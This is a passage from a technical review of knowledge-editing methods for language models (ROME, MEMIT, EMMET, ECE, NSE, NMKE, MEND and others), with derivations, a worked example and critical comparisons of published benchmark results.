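### Standing in for the old keys

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model already uses, but both formulas need only the product $K_0K_0^T$. The ROME and MEMIT papers estimate it by running Wikipedia text through the model and collecting keys, 100,000 of them for GPT-J. They average $kk^T$ over the sample, which gives a covariance matrix (without subtracting the mean), and MEMIT multiplies the average by a weight $\lambda$:

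$$K_0K_0^T \approx \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[kk^T].$$

The estimate is needed only once per layer. A sum over $n$ keys is $n$ times their average, so $\lambda$ acts as the number of old keys the update is meant to preserve. For GPT-J, $\lambda$ is 15,000. In ROME's formula $\lambda$ cancels out, because the new fact must hold exactly, however much this changes the old ones.

The sample includes every token of the text, not just subject names. The method therefore protects the kinds of input common in Wikipedia and gives the Louvre's key no special treatment.

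### A worked example

A two-dimensional example is enough to compare the formulas. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which maps every key to itself, and let $K_0K_0^T$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, which old keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would produce. The new key is $(1,1)$ and its target value is $(1,3)$. Since $W$ maps the new key to $(1,1)$, the residual is $(0,2)$.

For MEMIT, add $kk^T$ to the old product and invert:

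$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac19 & \tfrac49\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ \tfrac29 & \tfrac89\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new key's second output rises by $\tfrac29 + \tfrac89$, from 1 to 2.11. The target was 3.

For ROME, $C^{-1}k = (\tfrac14, 1)$ and $k^TC^{-1}k = \tfrac54$, so

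$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

This reaches 3 exactly. The table adds a third case, MEMIT with $K_0K_0^T$ divided by ten, which is the same as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. The last column shows the damage on the original old keys in all three cases.

| Update | Second output for the new key (target 3) | Old key (2, 0) now returns | Old key (0, 1) now returns | Sum of squared changes to old outputs |
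|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 2.11 | (2, 0.44) | (0, 1.89) | 0.99 |
| MEMIT, λ divided by ten | 2.85 | (2, 0.74) | (0, 2.48) | 2.74 |
| ROME | 3.00 | (2, 0.80) | (0, 2.60) | 3.20 |

All three updates put four times as much weight on the second input coordinate as on the first, because the old keys use the second less. An update computed without the old keys would have weighted both equally and also reached 3, but with a total disturbance of 5.

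For a single fact, the methods change the weights in the same direction and differ only in how far they go. MEMIT's update equals ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^TC^{-1}k$. Here $s$ is 1.25, so MEMIT covers five-ninths of the distance, and dividing $\lambda$ by ten raises that to 93%. Damage grows with the square of the distance, so the last stretch towards the target does the most damage. Meng and colleagues found the same trade-off in GPT-J, where raising $\lambda$ lowered edit success and generalisation but improved locality.

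### EMMET: the same objective with and without an exact constraint

ROME and MEMIT looked like different algorithms for a while, partly because only MEMIT could edit in batches. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that both preserve the outputs for old keys while memorising new ones, and that they differ in whether the memorising must be exact. They then worked out the missing combination, an exact constraint for a whole batch, and called it EMMET:

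$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}} = R\,(K_1^TC^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}.$$

This formula is the same as ROME's when there is only one fact to edit. For several facts, it maps each new key exactly to its target value, as long as no new key is a linear combination of the others.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the formulas separately from MEMIT's practice of editing several layers, which had made earlier comparisons unfair. On 1,000 single CounterFact edits to one layer, ROME and MEMIT both had combined scores of 92.34 on GPT-J, and scored 91.69 and 90.86 respectively on Llama 2. In batches of up to 10,000, EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically. Performance on four standard language tasks also declined in the same way under both, although the researchers had hoped that EMMET's exact edits would do less harm to the model's other abilities. They suggest that exactness adds little because the key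 is averaged over many texts and is therefore only approximate.

For the batch results there is a simpler explanation. The matrix $K_1^TC^{-1}K_1$ was numerically unstable to invert, so they added 0.1 to each of its diagonal entries, and the constraint was then no longer exact. MEMIT's formula has an equivalent form that differs from this stabilised EMMET in one number:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\,(1\cdot I + K_1^TC^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{EMMET, stabilised}} = R\,(0.1\cdot I + K_1^TC^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}.$$

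Dividing $\lambda$ by ten in MEMIT gives the same update as stabilised EMMET. In the worked example, stabilised EMMET therefore reaches 2.85 rather than 3. This also explains why Gupta and colleagues found that EMMET needed a higher $\lambda$ than MEMIT to reach the same peak. Their batch experiments compared two settings of one method, so they provide little evidence about exact constraints.

### Ten thousand edits in 2022

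MEMIT normally spreads an edit over several neighbouring layers, on the theory that several small changes do less damage than one big one. In GPT-J, for example, it edits layers 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose with causal tracing. It searches for a target only at the last of these layers, and the target is the whole hidden state, not only the feed-forward output. It then works upwards from the lowest layer. In GPT-J, it assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 gets all the rest. It recomputes the keys and the gap after every layer because each change alters what later layers receive.

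Earlier work had tested at most 75 edits together. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J:

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

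The fine-tuned model scored well on edit success but produced very repetitive text. MEND barely changed the model, and ROME scored at chance because long sequences of its edits break the model. MEMIT was the only method that still worked, though it lowered locality by about ten points. These results were impressive for 2022, but the standard was lenient, because an edit counted as a success if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if the model would have said something else entirely.

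MEMIT took 7.44 hours to make the 10,000 edits, including 6.54 hours searching for target values. Computing the weight changes for all six layers took the other 0.90 hours, mostly to invert matrices whose size depends on the length of the keys, not the number of facts. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports similar totals for 10,000 edits, about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision.

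The closed-form step is fast, and the slow part is running thousands of small gradient searches. MEMIT's searches are independent, so they could run in parallel, although the original code ran them one by one. ROME's edits, which took 12.29 hours, can't run in parallel because each one starts from the model that the previous edit produced.

### What the early layers contribute

MEMIT's spreading rule assumes that a change made in layer 3 still points in roughly the same direction when it reaches layer 8. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with a batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, where the edited layers are 4 to 8. The cosine similarity between the change made at layer 4 and its effect at layer 8 was only 0.34, where 1 means the same direction. For the change made at layer 7, it was 0.72.

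As a result, the early layers close very little of the gap. If each layer had supplied its share, the remaining gap would have shrunk to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and then zero, but it measured 96%, 91%, 83%, 69% and 36%. Spreading the edit across layers still worked better than editing layer 8 alone, which left 55% of the gap.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, had reached a similar conclusion from a different test. They inserted each layer's share directly into the running model, one layer at a time, and measured the increase in the new answer's probability. In all three models they tried, the first edited layer's share raised the probability by less than 0.1, whereas a target computed separately for that layer raised it by nearly 1. Part of that difference arises because the first layer's share is only a fifth or a sixth of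 the full change. This does not affect the gaps measured by Liu and colleagues.

Li and colleagues' remedy, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and searches for a separate target at each, which doubles the slowest step. Liu and colleagues avoid the extra search by searching for a target only at the first edited layer. They insert that target, run the model forward, and use the resulting hidden states in the later layers as those layers' targets. The targets are consistent with one another because the model computes the later ones from the first.

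With this change, the remaining gap fell from 37% after the first layer to 3% after the last. The 3% isn't directly comparable with MEMIT's 36%, because the two methods aim at different targets and this one's target is designed to be reachable by the early layers. The model's answers are a better test. When Llama 3 generated text freely, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 94.3% to 99.8% on the edit prompts and from 48.0% to 61.0% on rewordings. BLUE got 96.9% and 60.1%, so on rewordings the main advantage over BLUE is avoiding the search. The change also concentrates most of the editing in the first layer, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

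### Sparse targets

Even an accurate target can get in the way of other edits. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, begin with the overlap between two facts $a$ and $b$ in the same layer. Each fact edited alone gives a change of the form $\Delta_a = r_a u_a^T$, where $u_a$ depends only on the keys. The overlap between two such changes is then

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b \rangle = (r_a \cdot r_b)\,(u_a \cdot u_b).$$

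If the residuals are at right angles, the overlap is zero, however similar the keys are. A large positive overlap makes the two changes add up and disturb other knowledge more, and a large negative one makes them partly cancel.

MEMIT searches for each fact's residual separately, so the search can't take the other residuals into account. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the residual's coordinates. This $\ell_1$ penalty pushes unimportant coordinates towards zero, and residuals with fewer large coordinates are less likely to collide. In the worked example, the residual was $(0,2)$, so the first row of every $\Delta$ was all zeros.

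On Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty cut the average size of $r_a \cdot r_b$ from 541 to 251 while barely affecting how well each target produced its answer. Shorter residuals would also lower that number, so the drop alone doesn't show that the directions separated. Chen and colleagues offer better evidence: the largest coordinates kept their size while the small ones shrank.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, the penalty raised exact answers to the edit prompts from 92.3% with MEMIT to 99.9%. The gain was larger on other prompts, where the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's 70.0% of the time, up from 41.9%. Generalisation barely changed (70.4% to 71.7%). On GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT had done less damage, the match rate rose only from 62.9% to 67.1%. The penalty can also be combined with other update formulas, including AlphaEdit's, because it changes only the target.

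### Orthogonal residuals across layers

HORSE, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models*, applies a similar idea to layers. It removes from each layer's residual the part that points the same way as the previous layer's:

$$R^{l}_{\text{new}} = R^{l} - c\,R^{l-1}, \qquad c = \frac{R^{l-1} \cdot R^{l}}{R^{l-1} \cdot R^{l-1}}.$$

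If the previous layer's residual were $(0,2)$ and this layer's $(1,3)$, HORSE would keep only $(1,0)$. This is nearly the opposite of MEMIT's rule, under which all layers push towards one target. Gu and colleagues argue that HORSE's rule prevents layers from repeating each other's work. But layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream, so an edit could need several layers to push in the same direction.

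HORSE also differs from MEMIT in using a trained hypernetwork to produce the residuals, instead of a gradient search for each fact. It edits the last six layers, following an earlier hypernetwork method called MALMEN, and doesn't use causal tracing to choose them. It replaces the Wikipedia covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix and relies on training examples of unrelated facts to protect old knowledge.

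With 8,000 zsRE edits on Llama 2, HORSE had 90.25% edit success, 86.27% generalisation and 60.24% locality. MALMEN's figures were 90.14%, 82.86% and 45.82%, and MEMIT's were much lower. Without the orthogonal step, HORSE's locality was still 58.03%, so the step contributes only about two of the 14 points by which HORSE beats MALMEN. Training the hypernetwork matters far more, since edit success fell to 37.24% without it. Gu and colleagues report that 100 edits took 8.85 seconds, slightly less than MALMEN's 9.14, but this excludes the time spent training the hypernetwork.

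## Selecting neurons and sharing computation between similar facts

MEMIT changes every neuron in the layers it edits and runs a separate gradient search for every fact. Zhang and colleagues designed ECE to change fewer neurons and do less searching. It edits only the highest-scoring neurons and uses them to group similar facts, so that the facts in a group share most of one search. Zhang and colleagues argue that explaining where a model holds each fact makes the edits better as well as faster.

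### Scoring the neurons

ECE comes in three variants, which score neuron $i$ in different ways:

$$\text{activation} = |a_i|, \qquad \text{weight importance} = |W_{ij}|, \qquad \text{residual sensitivity} = a_i\,w_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation for the fact, $W_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ is the neuron's column of the output matrix. The activation score is high for neurons that respond strongly to the prompt, weight importance is high for those with strong connections, and residual sensitivity is high for those that add a lot to the residual stream.

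Two of these formulas are incomplete as printed, and the appendix doesn't complete them. Weight importance lacks a rule for combining a neuron's thousands of weights into one number, and residual sensitivity multiplies a number by a column, which gives a vector instead of a single number.

None of the three scores uses the fact's answer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiNE, a method that scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output weights promote the old answer.

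Writing $Q_i$ for the score, ECE keeps the smallest set of neurons $I$ that reaches a share $p$ of the total:

$$\text{minimise } |I| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in I} Q_i \;\ge\; p \sum_i Q_i.$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and four neurons score 5, 3, 1 and 1, ECE keeps the two that score 5 and 3. Zhang and colleagues use 0.8 for every model because it worked best in a trial with Llama 3 and CounterFact.

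Selecting neurons that account for 80% of the total score can still mean selecting a lot of them. ECE would keep about 80% of the neurons if they all scored about equally, and about half if the scores were distributed like the absolute values of normally distributed numbers. FiNE, by comparison, picks about 20 neurons per fact. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many neurons ECE selects.

ECE also adds up the scores of all the facts in a batch before it selects the neurons to edit. A batch of 100 facts therefore shares one set of neurons, and the edit to the fact about the Eiffel Tower can change neurons that scored highly only for other facts. ECE uses the neuron sets for individual facts only to group the facts.

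### Sharing the search

To compare two facts, ECE takes the Jaccard distance between their sets of neurons, $A$ and $B$:

$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one fact has neurons 1 to 4 and another has neurons 2 to 5, they share three of five neurons, so the distance between them is 0.4. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the batch into groups of facts with small distances between them. In each group, the fact with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the anchor.

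The search for target values has two stages. For 20 steps, ECE works only on the anchor, looking for a shift $U$ in the hidden state that makes the model give the anchor's new answer. Every fact in the group then starts from that shift and gets five steps of its own:

$$U = \arg\min_{\delta}\, -\log P_{h_{\text{anc}}+\delta}[\,o^*_{\text{anc}}\,], \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\, -\log P_{h_i+U+\delta}[\,o^*_i\,], \qquad z_i = h_i + U + \delta_i.$$

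Searching separately for each of 100 facts, at 25 steps per fact, takes 2,500 steps. With ten groups, ECE takes $10 \times 20 = 200$ shared steps and $100 \times 5 = 500$ individual ones, or 700 in total. Even with all 100 facts in one group, it would take 520, because each fact still needs its own 5 steps. The abstract describes the method as "batch optimization in a single gradient step", but the method itself uses 25 steps. For GPT2-XL, the appendix gives a total of 20 steps but not how ECE divides them.

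Another objection to the shared stage is that ECE groups facts by the neurons they use, while the shift $U$ depends on the anchor's new answer. Suppose the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in the same group, with the tower as anchor, and the edits move the tower to Rome and the Louvre to Berlin. The search for the Louvre then starts with a push towards "Rome" and has five steps to reach "Berlin". The push may still help by making the model produce a city. But it also makes the two residuals more alike, and according to Chen and colleagues' overlap formula, edits with similar keys and similar residuals interfere with each other most.

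Some evidence supports the assumption that similar facts use similar neurons. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) found that locating only 200 facts, about a quarter of its dataset, gave better overall results than locating all of them. The paper concludes that related facts lie close together in the model. But the same result would appear if the edits didn't depend much on location.

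### Updating only the selected neurons

For the weight change, ECE solves MEMIT's least-squares problem with the unselected neurons held fixed. With hats marking the parts that belong to the selected neurons, the solution is

$$\hat\Delta = R\,\hat K_1^T\,(\hat K_0 \hat K_0^T + \hat K_1 \hat K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $\hat K_0 \hat K_0^T$ consists of the matching rows and columns of MEMIT's Wikipedia estimate.

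The earlier two-dimensional example for ROME and MEMIT shows the effect. The new key was $(1,1)$, where each coordinate is one neuron. The residual was $(0,2)$, and the old keys gave a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

| Neurons changed | Second output for the new key (target 3) | Squared change to old outputs | Squared shortfall plus squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (MEMIT) | 2.11 | 0.99 | 1.78 |
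| Second only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| First only | 1.40 | 0.64 | 3.20 |

MEMIT minimises the quantity in the last column, so leaving neurons out can never lower it. If selecting neurons improves an edit, it must do so through something this objective doesn't measure, such as old knowledge that the Wikipedia sample represents poorly.

The printed formula for the residual, $R = V_1 - \hat W \hat K_1$, has a mistake. It subtracts only the output of the selected neurons from the target, so the update would make those neurons also reproduce what the others already contribute. If ECE selected only the second neuron in the example, the first output would rise from 1 to 1.5, although it was already correct. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) prints the same formula for a closely related method, NSE, but its pseudo-code correctly uses the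 gap between the full hidden state and its target.

Independently of how it chooses neurons, ECE adds the new facts' keys to $K_0K_0^T$ after each batch, so that later edits preserve those facts too. It also computes all the target values on the original model, before making any edits.

### Results for 2,000 edits

Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models, in 20 batches of 100. Their table leaves out AlphaEdit, a strong competitor from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, which restricts each weight change to directions that the old keys hardly use. ECE's paper cites AlphaEdit, and Fang and Jiang are among ECE's authors. The AlphaEdit and NSE papers both used the same test and report identical CounterFact scores for MEMIT, so the results can go side by side. Each cell gives edit success, generalisation and locality on CounterFact, in per cent:

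| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.85 / 10.58 / 89.48 | 16.22 / 18.56 / 83.11 | 22.23 / 24.34 / 78.53 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 / 64.65 / 51.56 | 98.55 / 95.50 / 63.64 | 94.70 / 85.82 / 60.50 |
| ECE, activation | 92.90 / 82.85 / 80.93 | 98.82 / 95.73 / 74.25 | 95.90 / 85.90 / 72.80 |
| ECE, weight importance | 99.60 / 90.65 / 87.24 | 100.00 / 96.35 / 79.41 | 96.20 / 89.10 / 78.44 |
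| ECE, residual sensitivity | 97.50 / 85.25 / 87.93 | 100.00 / 96.45 / 79.99 | 98.60 / 88.30 / 77.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 / 94.22 / 67.88 | 99.75 / 96.38 / 75.48 | 99.50 / 93.95 / 66.39 |
| NSE | 96.14 / 78.42 / 87.66 | 99.55 / 91.92 / 78.96 | 96.80 / 87.72 / 72.10 |

ECE outperforms MEMIT by a very large margin on Llama 3, where MEMIT performs very poorly. On the other two models, MEMIT already does well on edit success and generalisation, and most of ECE's gain is in locality.

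ECE's advantage over AlphaEdit is also in locality. The weight-importance variant leads by 19 points on Llama 3, 12 on GPT2-XL and 4 on GPT-J, but AlphaEdit generalises better on Llama 3 and GPT2-XL. On zsRE, the two are within about a point of each other on Llama 3 and GPT-J, but AlphaEdit is well ahead on GPT2-XL, with 94.81% edit success against ECE's 86.71%. Leaving AlphaEdit out of the table therefore makes ECE look more dominant than it is, although ECE would still have compared well.

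The generated text has a problem that these scores don't measure. One edit changed the maker of the Triumph TR8, a British sports car, to Boeing. After ECE's edits, Llama 3 described the TR8 as a twin-engine business jet with a range of up to 4,500 nautical miles. The model no longer treats the TR8 as a car, which is the "essence drift" that Meng and colleagues had seen with ROME. Zhang and colleagues present this passage as a success, and it is more coherent than ROME's output, which repeats the names of car makers.

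### Where the time goes

Zhang and colleagues timed each method on zsRE. These are the average seconds per batch:

| Method | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 27 | 49 | 68 |
| ROME | 422 | 765 | 915 |
| MEMIT | 223 | 335 | 484 |
| ECE, activation | 119 | 187 | 217 |
| ECE, weight importance | 105 | 178 | 214 |
| ECE, residual sensitivity | 148 | 199 | 232 |

The paper reports a headline average speedup of 3.27 but doesn't list the comparisons behind it. The fastest variant, weight importance, is 4.0 to 4.3 times as fast as ROME and 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast as MEMIT. MEMIT is the fairer baseline because ROME wasn't designed for batch editing. MEND is faster than all of them, but almost all its edits on zsRE failed. According to the appendix, the timing runs used different settings from the main experiments, but the paper doesn't specify them.

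Nearly all of ECE's speedup probably comes from sharing the search between similar facts. Choosing neurons can't make a gradient step much faster, because the search adjusts a hidden state and still has to run the model above the edited layer. Choosing neurons can speed up the closed-form step, where the time needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size. Keeping 80% of the neurons would cut that time by about half.

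NSE's timings support this, because NSE selects neurons but doesn't share the search. On Llama 3, Jiang and colleagues measured 5.54 seconds per edit for MEMIT, 5.46 for NSE without its repeated passes, and 6.23 for NSE with them.

MEMIT could reduce ECE's time advantage by running its 100 searches in parallel. Both methods would then need 25 rounds of gradient steps, although ECE's first 20 would cover only the anchors. ECE's remaining time savings would depend on whether the graphics card could handle 100 facts at once.

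Sharing may also reduce locality. Apart from sharing, ECE's activation variant resembles NSE without repeated passes in most respects. Both use the same score and threshold, and both compute targets on the original model. On Llama 3, ECE's locality is 6.7 points lower than that version's (80.93% against 87.58%), while its generalisation is 6.0 points higher. The same differences are smaller on GPT-J and almost absent on GPT2-XL. The comparison is rough because the results come from two papers, but it casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' statement that the speedup doesn't compromise effectiveness.

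### Does it matter which neurons?

The weight-importance score, as printed, depends only on the model's weights, so a neuron gets the same score for every fact. Yet the variant that uses this score is the fastest and generalises best on zsRE for all three models, and on Llama 3 it also has the best edit success and generalisation with CounterFact. These results are awkward for the method because its stated advantage is that it adapts to each fact.

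It also makes the clustering hard to understand. If every fact has the same set of neurons, all the Jaccard distances are zero and k-means has no basis for grouping the facts. So either Zhang and colleagues computed something other than the printed formula, or their best variant shares searches among arbitrary groups of facts.

The appendix tests different values of the threshold $p$, but it doesn't compare the selected neurons with random ones or with all neurons. The most relevant evidence comes from NSE. After updating the layers, NSE checks which hidden states are still far from their targets and repeats the update for those facts. Jiang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured edit success, generalisation and locality on CounterFact:

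| Version of NSE | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.14 / 78.42 / 87.66 | 99.55 / 91.92 / 78.96 | 96.80 / 87.72 / 72.10 |
| All neurons edited | 96.00 / 77.13 / 87.68 | 99.50 / 91.52 / 79.08 | 96.30 / 85.11 / 73.08 |
| No repeated passes | 95.65 / 76.89 / 87.58 | 98.65 / 90.62 / 77.90 | 95.75 / 86.31 / 71.89 |
| Targets computed on the edited model | 98.90 / 91.18 / 76.60 | 99.65 / 94.98 / 74.03 | 96.90 / 90.05 / 61.73 |

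Selecting neurons improves generalisation by 0.4 to 2.6 points. It doesn't improve locality on any of the three models, although protecting other knowledge is the main reason for selecting neurons. Computing the targets on the original model has a much larger effect, raising locality by 5 to 11 points and lowering generalisation by 2 to 13. ECE computes its targets this way, which could account for much of its lead over AlphaEdit in locality.

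None of these removals brings NSE close to MEMIT's scores on Llama 3, so the table doesn't show why MEMIT breaks down there. One possible reason is that MEMIT lacks the protection of earlier edits' keys, which NSE and ECE both have and which Jiang and colleagues didn't remove. But Fang and colleagues include those keys in their formula for MEMIT in sequential editing, so the MEMIT baseline may have had the same protection.

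The choice of score made almost no difference in NSE. Jiang and colleagues replaced the activation score with ECE's weight importance and residual sensitivity, and every CounterFact accuracy metric stayed within half a point. On Llama 3, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 changed edit success by at most 2.1 points at each of three batch sizes. These results weaken the explanation, but they may allow more efficient editing, since a low threshold leaves a much smaller matrix to invert.

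Some of NSE's figures should be read with caution. For Llama 3 on zsRE, the main comparison gives 62.29% edit success, but a table tracking the repeated passes gives 91% to 92%. Another table reports results for layers 27–32 of GPT-J, which has only 28 layers. The table of results with components removed, however, is consistent with the main CounterFact results.

Pan and colleagues ran a control for FiNE in which they replaced the selected neurons with random ones and kept the editing procedure the same. They tested single edits on a dataset of counterfactual Wikidata facts. In Llama 3, edit success stayed at 100%, but accuracy on questions that refer to the subject by another name fell from 89.6% to 79.0%, and the share of the subject's other attributes that stayed unchanged fell from 90.5% to 84.1%. In GPT-J, edit success fell from 99.8% to 85.6% and accuracy on alternative names fell from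 90.6% to 60.8%, but the share of other attributes that stayed unchanged did not fall.

So the choice of neurons can matter when a method edits only about 20 of them. But part of FiNE's advantage could come from which layers it edits, because its selected neurons are mostly in the upper layers, while random neurons drawn from the whole model would be spread more evenly. In Llama 2, editing random neurons scored 73.9% on alternative names. Editing the highest-scoring neurons from layer 5 did no better, at 73.7%, but editing those from layer 20 reached 87.3%.

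To test whether ECE's gains come from its choice of neurons, an experimenter would vary only which neurons the update may change, keeping the targets, groups and protected keys fixed. It is essential to compare ECE's selection with several random sets of the same size from the same layers. Using neurons selected for a different batch would also test whether the selection depends on the facts. If these sets did just as well, fact-specific explanation would not be the cause of ECE's gains. The clustering needs a similar test, with random groups of the same sizes.

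### Masking AlphaEdit's update

Later methods continue to select neurons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MicroEdit*, choose them with a sparse autoencoder. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More* (2025), start from AlphaEdit's weight change and apply it only to some of the neurons. Their method, NMKE, first amplifies each neuron's contribution $s_i$ to the hidden state $x$ and measures how much more likely the answer $y$ becomes:

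$$\text{importance}_i = \log p(y \mid x + \lambda s_i) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

NMKE then selects "knowledge-general" neurons, which have positive importance for many of the prompts in a batch, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which have very high importance for at least one. The number selected varies from batch to batch and is larger when importance is spread evenly over many neurons. In Llama 3, the mask keeps between about 6,100 and 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each edited layer, so it is not very sparse.

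The paper argues for editing general neurons by showing that the model depends heavily on them. In Llama 2, switching off ten of them cut accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model began to output brackets and corrupted symbols. Switching off ten neurons specific to that task lowered accuracy by only two points. But this dependence could just as well be a reason to leave the general neurons alone.

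Liu and colleagues tested NMKE on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, making edits one at a time:

| Test | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, 1,000 edits | AlphaEdit | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| zsRE, 1,000 edits | NMKE | 95% | 85% | 77% |
| zsRE, 2,000 edits | AlphaEdit | 32% | 28% | 6% |
| zsRE, 2,000 edits | NMKE | 94% | 85% | 71% |
| CounterFact, 2,000 edits | AlphaEdit | 22% | 13% | 4% |
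| CounterFact, 2,000 edits | NMKE | 98% | 67% | 38% |
| zsRE, 5,000 edits | AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| zsRE, 5,000 edits | NMKE | 86% | 74% | 59% |

AlphaEdit collapsed here, but it had 94% edit success after 2,000 zsRE edits in Fang and colleagues' test. They edited in batches of 100, which changed the model's weights 20 times instead of 2,000. These results therefore can't be used to rank NMKE against ECE or NSE. The gap between AlphaEdit and NMKE was already smaller with batches of four, with 68% edit success for AlphaEdit and 90% for NMKE after 2,000 edits.

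The mask clearly helps AlphaEdit keep working over long sequences of edits, but this could be because it blocks about half of every weight change. In layer 8, the weights moved less than half as far under NMKE as under AlphaEdit (0.60 against 1.29 on average). Liu and colleagues also tried scaling each neuron's update by its importance instead of blocking some neurons completely. After 1,000 edits, scaling gave about the same edit success but ten points lower locality, which favours a hard mask over a soft one. A test with a random mask of the same size would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

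Computing the importance scores can also be slow. In this set-up, AlphaEdit took 22.16 seconds per edit, and NMKE with the score above took 30.42. A score that was faster to compute cut NMKE's time to 22.25 seconds. With the faster score, NMKE's edit success after 1,000 edits was one point lower, its generalisation three points lower and its locality four points higher.

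## Editing without a separate optimisation for each fact

ECE shortens the gradient search for each fact, while three other approaches remove it. A hypernetwork such as MEND's turns a single gradient into a weight change. UltraEdit does the same with a formula instead of a trained network. Ordinary fine-tuning takes many gradient steps but shares them among all the facts. None of the three requires locating where the model stores a fact.

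### How MEND corrects a gradient

Suppose a layer computes $v = Wu$, and let $L$ be the loss, which falls as the new answer becomes more likely. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of $L$ with respect to $v$. The weight $W_{ab}$ affects the loss only by multiplying $u_b$ and adding the result to $v_a$, so its derivative is $\delta_a u_b$. For the whole matrix,

$$\nabla_W L = \delta\,u^T.$$

A prompt with several tokens gives a sum of such terms, one per token. Each term is a rank-one matrix, so two vectors describe it completely. In GPT-2 XL, the two vectors contain 8,000 numbers in total, compared with about ten million in the full matrix.

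Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, used this to make a hypernetwork affordable. A network that took the full gradient as input would be far too large. MEND's network $g$ takes the two vectors and returns two corrected ones, which form the weight change:

$$(\tilde u, \tilde\delta) = g(u, \delta), \qquad W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^T.$$

The number $\alpha$ is a learned step size. ROME's update has the same shape, but MEND gets both vectors from the trained network.

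MEND's hypernetwork has one hidden layer and starts as the identity function, so before training, MEND applies a rescaled version of the ordinary gradient. Each training step takes a sample edit, applies the resulting weight change, and measures two losses on the edited model. The first is low if the model gives the new answer to a reworded question, and the second is low if its predictions for an unrelated input haven't changed. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork. Generalisation and locality are therefore explicit training goals, whereas ROME's search never uses a rewording of the question.

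For single edits to GPT-J, MEND had a success rate of 88% (averaged over edit prompts and related inputs), against 80% for fine-tuning, and did less damage to the model's other predictions. But MEND's training covers only what its losses measure. After an edit naming López Obrador as president of Mexico, a small model also named him as vice president. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the unrelated training examples, which were too easy to teach MEND such distinctions. They also note that rewordings don't test portability, which *PropMEND* (2025) tries to improve by changing MEND's training losses.

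### MALMEN: merging many corrections

MEND edits a batch of facts by adding up their weight changes, which works for a few facts. On BART-base, a small model, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, it took only 98 seconds but barely changed the model's answers.

A small example shows how adding weight changes can fail. Suppose the layer has a single output, which should rise by 1 for the key $(1,0)$ and fall by 1 for the key $(1,1)$. The weight change $(1,0)$ achieves the first edit and $(-0.5,-0.5)$ achieves the second. Their sum, $(0.5,-0.5)$, raises the output for the first key by only 0.5 and leaves the output for the second unchanged. The weight change $(1,-2)$ would achieve both edits exactly.

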